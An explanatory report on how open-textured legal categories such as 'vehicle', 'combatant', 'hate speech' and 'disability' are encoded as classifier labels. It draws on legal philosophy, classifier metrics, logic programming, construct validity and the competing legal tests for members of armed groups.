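# Turning open-textured legal categories into classifier labels: targeting, hate speech and disability benefits

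## Open texture, thick concepts and classifiers

Many legal categories, such as "combatant", "hate speech" and "disability", have clear cases but no complete list of conditions that settles every case. "Vehicle" is another, and legal philosophers have used it since the 1950s to study how people apply general words to particular things. The example comes from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but people can argue about whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes.

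Hart held that a general word must have some standard instances that nobody doubts, because otherwise nobody could use it to communicate a rule. These instances make up the word's core, and around them lies what Hart called the penumbra, the cases that share some features with the standard instances but lack others. A bicycle has wheels and carries a person, like a car, but has no engine. In the core a judge can reason by deduction: no vehicles may enter, a car is a vehicle, so this car may not enter. In the penumbra the judge lacks the second premise. Once someone has classed roller skates as vehicles, the judge can deduce that they may not enter, but cannot deduce whether to class them that way. "Fact situations do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded," Hart wrote, and somebody has to take responsibility for the label. He thought that a good decision in the penumbra depends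 on some idea of what the law ought to be.

The example was also a defence of ordinary legal certainty. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, reads it as a reply to the American legal realists, some of whom focused so much on difficult appeal cases that they underestimated how often a rule gives a clear answer. Disputes that reach a court are a skewed sample of the situations a rule covers. The same caution applies to any category a machine has to handle, because a few striking borderline cases do not show how common such cases are.

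Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied that even the core is less secure than Hart supposed. In his example, a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without understanding its purpose. He also seemed to think that words get their meaning only from the context of use, which Schauer believes weakened his argument. The memorial is a difficult case for the rule only because the word "vehicle" ordinarily covers a truck, whereas a bed of poppies would pose no difficulty.

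Schauer prefers another of Fuller's examples, a railway station that bans sleeping to stop homeless people from living there. A passenger who nods off while waiting for a late train is clearly asleep. Schauer's argument about language is stronger, but Fuller's point about rules still holds. A sensor that detected sleep perfectly would still flag the passenger, whom the station had no reason to remove.

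### Waismann's porous concepts and Hart's open texture

The term "open texture" is older than the park rule. Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher who had belonged to the Vienna Circle, introduced the idea in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". In German he called it *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. Waismann was attacking verificationism, the theory that a statement's meaning is the method of verifying it. He argued that nobody can conclusively verify even a statement as plain as "There is a cat next door".

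*Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a predicate P as having open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P applies to *a*. For example, a creature might look, feel and purr like a cat, but later grow to a gigantic size or come back to life after dying. The way people have used the word "cat" does not determine whether this creature is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. Waismann made the same point about gold, which seems to have an exact scientific definition, by imagining a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation.

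Some of these cases have already occurred. The word "mother" was clear enough while the woman who produced the egg was always the woman who carried the pregnancy. Reproductive technology separated the two roles, and the old usage could not settle which woman was the "real" mother. Speakers can decide such a case either way, give the word two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Shapiro and Roberts point out that some open texture can remain even then. They also note an objection: many philosophers hold that words for natural kinds, such as gold, refer to divisions in nature that science will eventually trace, so the boundary exists even if nobody yet knows it. Even if this is true of gold, it hardly applies to "combatant" or "disability for work", because lawmakers drew those boundaries for their own purposes.

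Hart adopted the term and applied it to law in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that people who make rules work under two handicaps. They are relatively ignorant of fact, because they cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and their aims are therefore relatively indeterminate. The council that banned vehicles from the park had decided that quiet there matters more than the convenience of motorists, but it had never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. When that case arises, somebody has to choose between the two interests, because inspecting the toy more closely will not settle the question. The choice makes the council's original aim more definite.

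Scholars disagree about how far Waismann and Hart were describing the same thing. Waismann claimed that a perfectly clear word could become vague if a freak case occurred, whereas Hart's cases are everyday objects that any park-keeper might meet. *Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton, 2023) argues that the two men wrote about different phenomena. It partly blames the English translation, which dropped the words "of concepts" and so encouraged people to apply the phrase "open texture" to law as a whole. *H. L. A. Hart and the "open texture" of language* (Bix, 1991) reads Hart as mainly making a policy argument that officials should apply rules in a way that leaves them some discretion. *On the Open Texture of Law* (Schauer, 2011) rejects the claim that law has an open texture over and above that of its language.

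This report needs only the broad sense of the term, which is that however carefully someone defines a concept, cases can arise that the definition does not settle. But the disagreement matters in practice because, if Waismann is right, no drafter can write a complete definition. Hart added that nobody should want one, even as an ideal, because it would settle questions before anyone could see what was at stake.

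### Other reasons why a rule may be unclear

Vagueness is the concept closest to open texture. Waismann called a word vague if its actual use fluctuates, as with "heap" or "pink", and he thought that more accurate rules could remove the vagueness. A law that gives free bus travel to "elderly" residents is vague, and a council can fix most of the problem by writing "aged 65 or over" instead. More accurate rules can't remove open texture, because nobody knows in advance where the gaps will appear.

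An ambiguous expression has two or more meanings, and the difficulty disappears once everyone knows which one is intended. The textbook example is the English contract case *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), about a cargo of cotton due to arrive from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships of that name sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The name clearly applied to both ships, so neither was a borderline case.

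Sometimes lawmakers leave the gap deliberately. A legislature may require an industry to charge a "fair rate" and have a regulator work out, after an inquiry, what that means for each trade. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* treats delegating discretion this way as sensible in fields where cases vary too much for a uniform rule. The lawmakers know about the gap from the start and have chosen who will fill it, whereas they did not foresee a case like the toy car.

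Essentially contested concepts are a separate category. The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the phrase in 1956 for concepts, such as democracy, whose proper use is the subject of lasting and reasonable dispute. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, permits certain restrictions on expression if they are "necessary in a democratic society". Two judges may know every fact about a restriction and still disagree about whether it is necessary, because they hold rival views of what democracy requires.

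A legal term can have several of these problems at once. "Disability" is vague in degree, legislatures often leave its details to agencies, and theorists disagree about what it means at all. These problems need different solutions when the term is turned into a classifier label. A numerical cut-off removes vagueness but does not settle a dispute of principle.

### Thick concepts

Some words also evaluate what they describe, and philosophers call the concepts behind them thick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label to the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who in 1985 described such concepts as both guided by the world and action-guiding. Someone who calls an act selfish criticises it and also claims that the person put their own interests ahead of other people's. Thin concepts such as good, bad and wrong evaluate with little or no description,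 while purely descriptive concepts such as square carry no evaluation. Law has long used thick concepts such as murder, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* lists as an example.

"Hateful" is a strong candidate for a thick concept. It describes a remark as expressing intense hostility towards somebody, and it condemns the remark. An objectionable remark that is merely rude, false or tactless isn't hateful. One informal test for a thick concept is to use the word and then deny the evaluation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker calls it selfish to take the last piece of cake, then denies meaning that there is anything bad about it. Most people find that odd, and the same denial sounds at least as odd after calling a post hateful.

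Philosophers disagree about what the oddity proves. Some hold that the evaluation is part of the word's meaning. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, think that speakers convey it only because everyone assumes that people who use the word share the usual attitude. People who reject an older sexual morality, for instance, can recognise what others call "lewd" without condemning it. If the second group is right, a label might keep the description without the condemnation, though some of the first group argue that the two cannot be separated.

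"Disabled" is a more doubtful candidate. Savulescu and Kahane (2011), in *Disability*, argue that the ordinary concept is normative, because nobody could sensibly grant that a condition is a disability and then ask whether it is bad. They propose an explicitly evaluative definition, which they admit departs from everyday use. It defines a disability as a stable physical or psychological property that significantly reduces a person's wellbeing in given circumstances, leaving aside the effects of prejudice. On this account, asthma and short-sightedness are disabilities, and deafness may be a trivial one for someone living in a well-resourced deaf community.

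The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* makes the opposite observation about usage. Everyday talk about disability may lean towards the negative, but people do not hear "harmless disability" as a contradiction, and they can ask whether a disability is bad without being confused. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes's influential mere-difference view holds that being disabled does not by itself make a person worse off. The usage evidence favours the sceptics, at least for the everyday word "disability".

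Legal definitions that do not call an impairment bad can still require evaluation. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, quoted in *Definitions of disability, impairment, and rehabilitation*, covers an impairment that "substantially limits one or more of the major life activities". To apply this definition, somebody has to judge which activities are major and how much limitation is substantial.

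### Rules and standards

Lawmakers can choose how much of this judging to do in advance. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule. The legislature has already judged what speed is acceptable, so a police officer needs only a speed reading to apply it. A duty to drive safely is a standard, which leaves drivers to judge what is safe, though a court may later decide they were wrong.

Rules and standards fail in different ways. A speed limit penalises a careful driver doing 55 on an empty road at dawn but not a reckless one doing 45 in thick fog. A duty to drive safely fits both cases, but it leaves drivers uncertain about what is required, and courts apply it inconsistently. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* uses the duty of care in negligence law to explain when each works better. Reasonable care means taking precautions that avert substantial harm without sacrificing too much else. Stopping,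 looking and listening at a crossing sacrifices almost nothing, unless the car is carrying a man who is bleeding to death. Because such combinations of circumstances are endless, the law uses a standard. A rule works for killing because very few circumstances outweigh the harm, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are simple enough to list.

Software tends towards fixed rules because a program can only use what someone has specified or measured beforehand. Hart's warning that fixing the meaning of a general word gains predictability by deciding future cases without knowing what they will involve therefore applies to software too.

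### What a classifier needs

In 1958 Hart used the word "classifier" for the official who has to decide whether something falls under a rule. In computing, a classifier is a program that assigns things to categories. Hart also described how a judge might classify badly. The judge picks out three features of a standard car (it is normally used on land, can carry a person and is self-propelled) and treats them as the test of a vehicle in every context. Under this test, an electric toy car is a vehicle but bicycles and aeroplanes are not, whatever the purpose of the rule.

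Such a list is already an encoding, which means a legal category in a form that a machine can apply. This encoding is a set of written rules, but others are classifiers trained on examples or language models prompted with the category's definition.

Suppose a city trains a classifier to pick out vehicles with a camera at a park gate. The city first needs cases, say several thousand photographs of things that have come through the gate. Each case needs a label, which is the category value a person or machine assigns to it. Here, park wardens label each photograph "vehicle" or "not a vehicle". The program represents each case by its features, which are measurable properties such as width, speed and number of wheels. Some of these may be proxy features, which tend to go along with being a vehicle but don't make something one. In a simple version, the program multiplies each feature by a weight,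 adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the scores are high for the cases the wardens labelled vehicles and low for the others.

Somebody must then choose a threshold, the score above which the system counts a case as part of the category. A bicycle that scores 0.6 is a vehicle if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7. The choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the city prompts a language model instead, it doesn't have to train a classifier, but it still needs labelled cases to measure how well the model performs.

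Hart thought that an official, such as a judge, facing a penumbral case can only ask whether it resembles the plain case "sufficiently" in "relevant" respects. A trained classifier also works by resemblance to earlier cases. But the official takes the standard of relevance from the aims of the rule and the rest of the legal system, while the program's weights reflect whatever happened to separate the wardens' two piles of photographs.

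The following invented figures compare the camera's output with the wardens' labels for 1,000 new cases.

| | Wardens: vehicle | Wardens: not a vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: vehicle | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Camera: not a vehicle | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 40 cases that the camera wrongly labelled as vehicles are false positives, and the 20 vehicles it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of the camera's "vehicle" labels that were correct, 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of actual vehicles that the camera labelled as vehicles, 80 out of 100, or 80%. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall.

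The camera and the wardens agree in 940 cases out of 1,000, which sounds excellent. But vehicles are rare in this park, and a broken camera that never reported one would agree with the wardens 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures agreement between two labellers beyond what chance would give:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each labeller uses each label. The camera labels 12% of cases "vehicle" and the wardens label 10% that way, so by chance both would choose "vehicle" in 0.12 × 0.10 = 1.2% of cases and "not a vehicle" in 0.88 × 0.90 = 79.2%, a total of 80.4%. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0, the broken camera's score, is chance level.

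Researchers use kappa just as often to measure agreement between two people. In *The challenge of open-texture in law* (2024), 26 participants marked which words in a legal text were open-textured, and pairs of them agreed at an average kappa of 0.7. People can therefore identify open-textured words fairly consistently, but this result doesn't show whether they would interpret those words the same way.

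Calculating precision and recall also means treating the wardens' labels as correct. This is harmless for a car, but the label on a skateboard records a warden's choice, so a "false positive" may only be a disagreement with that warden. A high kappa between two wardens does not remove the problem, since both may have followed the same handbook and misunderstood the rule's purpose.

Three kinds of institution now use software whose labels are open-textured legal categories. Armed forces use it in targeting, to help identify combatants and civilians who have lost protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. A false positive here can kill someone the law protects. Online platforms use it to find hate speech among far more posts than their staff could read. Benefit agencies use it to help decide whether a disability keeps a claimant from working or how many hours of care a person will receive.

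## The steps from a legal test to a label

Before software can label a person, a post or a claim, people have to decide what the law covers, how to look for it and what will count as evidence. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) separates these decisions for military targeting. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful. Wolf argues that this duty covers every stage, because a mistake at any of them can get a civilian killed. Other writers on targeting software have mostly applied it to the person who approves the strike.

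An army first decides whom or what the law allows it to attack, either individually (a particular bridge) or as a class (all active members of an armed group). It then chooses a method for deciding who belongs to that class, chooses the features to sort people by, and does the sorting. If software has picked someone out from records, the army still has to identify and locate that person. Wolf does not treat labelling examples as a separate stage, but a trained classifier needs one. With that stage added, the sequence also applies to assessing posts on a platform and claims for a disability benefit.

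| Stage | Military target | Post | Benefit claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the law | Active members of armed group X are lawful targets | The rule covers posts that dehumanise certain groups | The benefit is for people whose impairment keeps them from working |
| Choosing a method | Soldiers on the spot, analysts, or software with an analyst | Moderators, or a classifier with moderators | A medical examination, or software that ranks files |
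| Choosing features | Uniform, phone records | Words, images, the account's history | Diagnosis, age, past jobs |
| Labelling examples | Records of known members and known civilians | Posts that moderators removed or left up | Claims the agency granted or refused |
| Producing a score | How likely the person is to be a member | How likely the post is to break the rule | How likely the claimant is to qualify |
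| Acting on it | Find the person and attack | Remove the post or show it to fewer people | Pay, refuse or ask for more evidence |

### What can go wrong at each stage

A mistake in reading the law affects every later case. If an army's lawyers wrongly treat a group of civilians as lawful targets, a more accurate classifier only finds more of those civilians. A benefits agency makes the same kind of mistake if it takes "unable to work" to mean unable to do one's old job when the statute means any job. Wolf found few signs that states plan to use software to interpret the law, so lawyers and commanders still do it.

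Every method has limits. A soldier who meets someone can see what they are doing, while a program working from phone records has only traces of past behaviour. A classifier that processes only a post's text will miss whatever the attached picture adds. But Wolf sees no reason why software must produce more false positives than people do. A slower human method also has military disadvantages, which the law allows commanders to weigh.

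Features that people outside the class share can mislead a classifier, and so can the source of its labelled examples. Wolf imagines training data in which most of the targets belong to one ethnic group and most of the civilians to another. The program may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign of being a target, and then flag civilians wherever the local population belongs to the first group. A benefits agency's examples may include refusals that a tribunal later overturned, and a classifier trained on the agency's first decisions will reproduce those mistakes.

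The scoring can also malfunction, for instance if a program misreads a date on a scanned medical form. Wolf distinguishes this from a poor choice of features, because the case never had the features it was scored as having.

Even a correct score can lead to action against the wrong case. During the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it mistook the embassy for another building. Nobody had decided that the embassy was a lawful target. The military manuals Wolf examined do not separate classifying a target from identifying it, probably because soldiers who meet an enemy face to face need to do only one. When software scores people from records, both steps are necessary, because someone must later establish that the person at an address is the person in the file. A benefits agency faces the same task when two claimants share a name.

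### Legally determinative and proxy features

Wolf's most useful distinction is between legally determinative features and other features. A legally determinative feature is a fact that itself makes a case fall under the category. Suppose lawyers have decided that certain people are lawful targets because they are transporting munitions for an armed group. A system that detected the transporting would be using the same fact as the lawyers, and its only problem would be how often it got that fact wrong.

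A proxy feature only correlates with the determinative ones. For example, combatants are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's armed forces, and a uniform is good evidence that they do. It is very good evidence in a war where all soldiers wear their army's uniform and nobody else does. In many modern conflicts, fighters mix with civilians and avoid wearing anything that would give them away, so no single proxy is strong enough to identify them.

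Whether a feature is a proxy depends on the legal rule. Age is only a rough guide to frailty, but if a council grants free bus travel to everyone over 65, age alone determines who qualifies. Comparing a group of people to vermin is enough to break a platform rule that bans such comparisons. Under a law against inciting hatred, the same words are only evidence, because someone may be quoting them to condemn them.

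When no single proxy is strong enough, a system can combine many weak ones into what Wolf calls a composite proxy feature. In Wolf's illustration, a person with all ten weak proxies has a 90% probability of belonging to the class. With nine, the probability might be 80% or 75%, depending on which is missing. A feature can also count against membership, and a single strong one could lower the probability to 0.1%.

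An example with invented figures shows how weak evidence adds up. Suppose that 1 person in 100 belongs to an armed group, and that each of ten features occurs in 60% of members and 30% of everyone else. Each feature is twice as common among members, so finding one doubles the odds of membership, from 1:99 to 2:99, or about 2%. Finding all ten doubles the odds ten times, to 1,024:99, or about 91%.

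This works only if the features are independent of each other among members and among non-members. If all ten recorded the same fact, the true probability would still be 2%, but the calculation would give 91%. Israel's Lavender system reportedly counted frequent changes of phone and address as signs of militancy, but both could result from fleeing the fighting. Training can correct for such overlaps only if the examples include enough of the people concerned.

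### Hand-written rules

The oldest way to encode a law is to rewrite it as rules that a computer can follow. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, did this for a large part of the 1981 Act, using Prolog, a programming language based on if-then statements. The first clause became, roughly:

*x* is a British citizen if *x* was born in the UK on or after 1 January 1983 and, at the time of the birth, a parent of *x* was a British citizen or settled in the UK.

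The program works backwards from the conclusion. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, it looks for a rule that would make him one, checks each condition and prompts the user for any missing facts. It can also display the rules behind its answer.

The Act contains vague phrases such as "good character", which the programmers did not try to define. The program could attach the phrase to its answer, so that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, a review by a research project on law and computing, points out that when the program asks users about such concepts, they may interpret them differently from the courts, which have the final say. The program, which *JusticeBot* (2023) puts at 150 rules, also left out case law, though hardly any existed when the team began. *JusticeBot* describes a later system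 that helps users with open-textured terms by showing them summaries of earlier cases.

The programmers also had to interpret words that were not vague. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown", but Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false. In one natural version of the rule, if both parents were unknown, the program could not prove that either qualified. It therefore took the contrary as shown and failed to make the child a citizen, the opposite of the Act's intended result. The programmers avoided this by having the program ask the user about the parents' status. They also had to assume a date on which such a child becomes a citizen, and chose the day of discovery because the day of birth may be unknown.

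Even a numerical rule requires choices of this kind. In a 2013 experiment reported by Robohub, researchers asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement. The task raised unexpected questions, such as whether a driver who goes over the limit, slows down and speeds up again has committed one offence or two.

Still, Sergot and colleagues found fewer ambiguities in the Act than they had expected, and anyone who disagrees with a choice can find the line where the programmers made it. But the large organisations that run legal software did not widely adopt logic programming, according to Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*. Their language, also called Catala, follows statutes in stating a general rule and then listing exceptions. It reports a conflict when two exceptions apply at the same time, and a gap when no rule applies. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the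 Loop*, note that Catala helped to uncover an error in the software that calculates French family benefits.

### How much of a regulation is open-textured?

Anyone turning a regulation into code would like to know beforehand which words will need interpreting. In *The challenge of open-texture in law*, Clement Guitton and colleagues tried to measure this using four European texts that they expected to contain many such words: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the parallel directive for law enforcement, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. They defined open texture broadly, including ambiguity, vagueness and contested concepts. Twenty law students, working in ten pairs, each read about 5,000 words, listed the open-textured ones and rated how open they were.

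The study's average kappa of 0.7 comes from a second round, in which the students reviewed their partners' lists. In the first round, when they worked alone, it was 0.24. So readers accept many of a colleague's suggestions but do not find the same words by themselves. The students' final list flagged 65.9% of the clauses in the four texts, and an earlier list by four people flagged 59.9%. For the GDPR alone, the share was 48% when both partners had to pick a word independently and 74.8% when one reader's suspicion was enough. These figures count clauses rather than cases, so a regulation full of open-textured words could still be clear in most cases.

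Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, tested two language models, gpt-3.5-turbo and llama-2-70b-chat, on the same task of finding open texture, using the GDPR. Twelve annotators assessed what the models found. The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. (The park camera, with a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%, would score 0.73.) gpt-3.5-turbo scored 0.84 and llama-2-70b-chat scored 0.67. Both are now several generations old, so newer models might well score higher. But the annotators again agreed poorly with each other, which limits what any score can show.

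### Classifiers trained on past decisions

A classifier can be trained without anyone writing down the conditions of the category. This is attractive for open-textured terms, since officials often agree on a case without being able to state a rule that covers it. The labels still contain interpretation, because each past decision reflects an official's reading of the law. Training turns those readings into weights without recording the reasons for them. If officials in two offices read "substantial" differently, the classifier will learn a mixture of the two readings that nobody chose.

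Someone also has to decide which recorded outcome the classifier should predict, and that outcome is often only a proxy for the category. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses models that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The programmes are meant for people with the greatest care needs, but many of the models predict future care costs because only costs are on record. COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition counts false arrests and misses crimes that never led to an arrest.

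A reviewer can find a doubtful line in a Prolog program by reading the code, but a substitution like this is hard to find by inspecting a classifier's weights, because they only show what helped to predict the outcome. The people who set up the training data had already decided that this was the right outcome to predict.

### Language models given the legal text

An agency can give a language model the statute, the guidance and the facts of a case in a prompt and ask for a label. The agency interprets the law when it decides which texts to include and how to phrase the question, and the rest of the interpretation comes from the model's training.

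*Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 50 tasks from 27 papers that used language models to measure social concepts. In 29 of the tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. One prompt, for example, asked only whether a post was offensive. Only four tasks used a detailed definition that set out what to include and exclude.

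A fuller definition helps only if the model applies it. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, cite research in which models judging text quality frequently relied on their own understanding of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. Desai and colleagues cite a study in which detailed definitions sometimes made the results worse. A model may therefore give plausible labels while applying an everyday sense of "hateful" instead of the test in the statute.

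The test may also change without anyone deciding to change it. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about an invented statute on certifying spacecraft. When the researchers asked each of the seven missed questions ten times, it answered wrongly every time. By April most of these failures had disappeared, although the model's name was the same.

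Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, a company that is developing a rules engine as an alternative, so they have an interest in the result. Their engine got all 225 of the benchmark's questions right, but it was executing the formal rules that defined the correct answers, so the score shows that it is consistent but not that it reads the law correctly. The April version handled most of the nested exceptions, so their evidence doesn't show that language models can't handle them. The unannounced change is the more serious problem for an agency, which has to treat claimants alike in March and April.

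Heydari and Leowald propose combining the methods by having a language model translate the law into formal rules and a separate program check the result. For a filing deadline, the checker can guarantee that the answer follows from the formal rules. For an open-textured question, it can guarantee only that the argument covers every required step and that each step follows from the one before. The checker will catch contradictions and gaps, but a consistent misreading of the statute could pass. They support the idea with an experiment in which 88.8% of a model's translations of French tax law were syntactically valid, meaning that the computer could parse them. This figure doesn't show how many got the tax right.

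### Construct validity

Each method produces a number or a label named after the legal category. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. A measure should look plausible (face validity), cover the concept fully (content validity) and agree with other well-tested measures of it (convergent validity). It should not track something else instead (discriminant validity). It should also predict related facts that were not used to build it (predictive validity) and support what researchers already know about the concept (hypothesis validity). Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure.

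The care-cost models show why one check is not enough. Their scores look plausible because sicker patients tend to cost more. But when Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one model, only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, although Black Americans are in worse health on average. Black patients had cost less in the past than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care. The score partly measured access, so it failed on discriminant validity. It also failed on predictive validity, because Black and white patients with the same score were not equally ill.

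A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when the thing it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this from validity. Britain's Universal Credit system calculated a claimant's income over a month that began when they submitted their claim. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit, while someone with the same salary but a different claim date would not. Testing the same income with several start dates would have revealed the fault.

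Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, show where a measure can diverge from the concept it is meant to capture, using text that demeans social groups as the example. They begin with everything people might mean by "demeaning" and narrow it to an explicit definition for certain groups. They then list linguistic patterns that fit the definition, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and only afterwards decide who or what will count the patterns. If the list omits common slurs, the fault is in the definition, and better counting would not fix it. Separating the definition from the counting also lets people who cannot read code, including members of the groups concerned, argue about the definition.

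A statute and the courts determine what a legal category such as "disability" covers, so an agency cannot choose its own definition, and even a clear and measurable one can be legally wrong. Most social science concepts lack this constraint, so researchers may choose their own definition of "demeaning" as long as they state it.

Most validation compares a model's labels with somebody else's. Desai and colleagues found this kind of check in nearly 40 of their 50 tasks, and no reported validation in eight. Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 tested only one aspect. Some comparisons used tiny samples, such as 50 posts out of 68,000, which could easily contain no examples of a rare category. The evidence comes from leading social science journals, so it does not show how armies, platforms or benefit agencies test their systems. In any field, though, two sets of labels can agree without measuring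 what they are meant to measure. For example, a new tool that predicts arrests will agree well with COMPAS, although neither measures crime.

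## Combatants and members of armed groups

Judging whether a targeting system measures the right thing requires knowing whom the law allows an army to attack. The basic rule is the principle of distinction, which requires the parties to a war to distinguish fighters from civilians at all times and to direct attacks only at military targets. The test for who counts as a fighter is close to a fixed rule in a war between states, but in a war against an armed group it is closer to a standard, and lawyers disagree about what that standard is.

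### Combatants in wars between states

For wars between states, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines a civilian as anyone who is neither a member of the armed forces nor part of a *levée en masse*, a spontaneous uprising of inhabitants against an approaching invader. Members of the armed forces are combatants, except for medical staff and chaplains.

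Combatant status depends on the group a person belongs to, not on what they are doing. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes and clarifies the law of war, set out this reading in its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009). Members of a regular army are not civilians, whatever their job, so an enemy may attack an army cook, a clerk or a soldier asleep in barracks. Nils Melzer, the legal adviser who wrote the Guidance, notes that cooks and administrators have a combatant's right to fight even though their work may never require it. This right, known as combatant privilege, protects captured soldiers from prosecution for lawful acts of war. In return, the enemy may attack those who hold it at any time until they leave active duty and return to civilian life.

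This status is easy to encode because it depends on enlistment, which the army records. Anyone with the personnel list could classify most people without exercising judgment. Borderline cases remain because militias and resistance movements that fight for a state may keep no such list. Members who hide among civilians or conceal their weapons can also be denied prisoner-of-war status if captured. The ICRC holds that they remain lawful targets. Otherwise, a force could gain civilian protection by failing to distinguish itself from civilians.

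### Two tests of membership in an armed group

A state fighting rebels does not normally accept that they have a right to fight, and it can prosecute them for taking up arms, so the exchange behind combatant status is missing. The treaties on these wars use the terms "civilian" and "organised armed group" without defining them. Armed groups seldom enrol people formally, and many of their members wear no uniform. Some people are connected to a group only through their family or clan, and the group may have forced others to join.

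The ICRC decided that membership in an armed group should depend on a person's function. It rejected treating all the rebels as civilians who lose their protection by fighting, because one side in the war would then have no armed forces. Its Guidance followed five meetings with legal experts between 2003 and 2008, but it expresses only the ICRC's view and does not bind states.

On this view, an organised armed group is only the military wing of the rebel side, and its members are only the people with a continuous combat function. This function is a lasting role in preparing, carrying out or commanding acts that amount to direct participation in hostilities, meaning acts that directly harm the enemy as part of the fighting. Someone whom the group has recruited, trained and equipped for this role has the function even before their first attack. People who only recruit, train, finance or write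 propaganda for the group do not have it, and neither do people who only buy, smuggle, make or maintain weapons outside specific operations. An army may infer the function from a uniform, certain weapons or repeated participation in fighting, but not from "abstract affiliation" or family ties.

The United States uses a broader test, which *Crowdsourced War* (Hathaway, Pe'er and Vera, 2025) reconstructs from the Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*. Under this test, belonging to an armed group fighting a state is enough to make someone a target, whatever their role. Membership can be formal, as shown by a uniform, an identity card or a membership list. It can also be functional, meaning that a person is so integrated into the group that an army can attribute the group's hostile intent to them. Following the group's orders is a sign of functional membership. Staying in its safe houses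 or travelling with it on operations can also show that someone belongs.

For several of these signs, the manual cites American court cases about detainees at Guantánamo Bay. The judges were deciding whether the government could keep holding people who had lawyers and could dispute the evidence. A person an army is about to bomb has no chance to dispute it, so evidence that justifies detention may not be enough to justify an attack.

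The table applies the tests to four people. "Civilian" means the person keeps their protection unless they take a direct part in the fighting.

| Person | State army | Armed group, ICRC test | Armed group, US test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Target if enlisted | Civilian | Target if a formal or functional member |
| Recruiter | Target if enlisted | Civilian, unless the role also includes fighting | Target if a formal or functional member |
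| Political official | Civilian if outside the armed forces | Civilian | Target if part of the group that is fighting |
| Fighter who has left | Civilian after leaving active duty | Civilian after returning to civilian life | Target until the break is unambiguous |

The cook is the hardest case for the ICRC's test, under which a state army's cook is a lawful target but a rebel cook who feeds just as many fighters is not. Critics consider this unfair to states. One reply is that the state's cook, unlike the rebel cook, wears a uniform and has a combatant's legal privileges, and that an army allowed to attack anyone who feeds fighters would struggle to spare the fighters' relatives. This reply is weaker when the group has brigades, ranks and a payroll, because its cooks may then be as easy to tell from relatives as a state's are.

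The political official's status depends on how the group is defined. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as a military wing, and its administration employed police officers and civil defence workers. The ICRC distinguishes a party to a conflict from that party's armed forces, so under its approach a Hamas official with no military role is a civilian. Under the US test, the official's status depends largely on whether the "group" is all of Hamas or only its military wing.

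The largest practical difference concerns fighters who have left. Hathaway and colleagues point out that the US test makes membership easier to establish than to end. Someone who stops turning up remains a target, however much time passes, until there is concrete evidence of a break, such as a formal renunciation or participation in an official reconciliation programme. But publicly renouncing the group may provoke it to take revenge, and many people have no way to inform the enemy that they have left.

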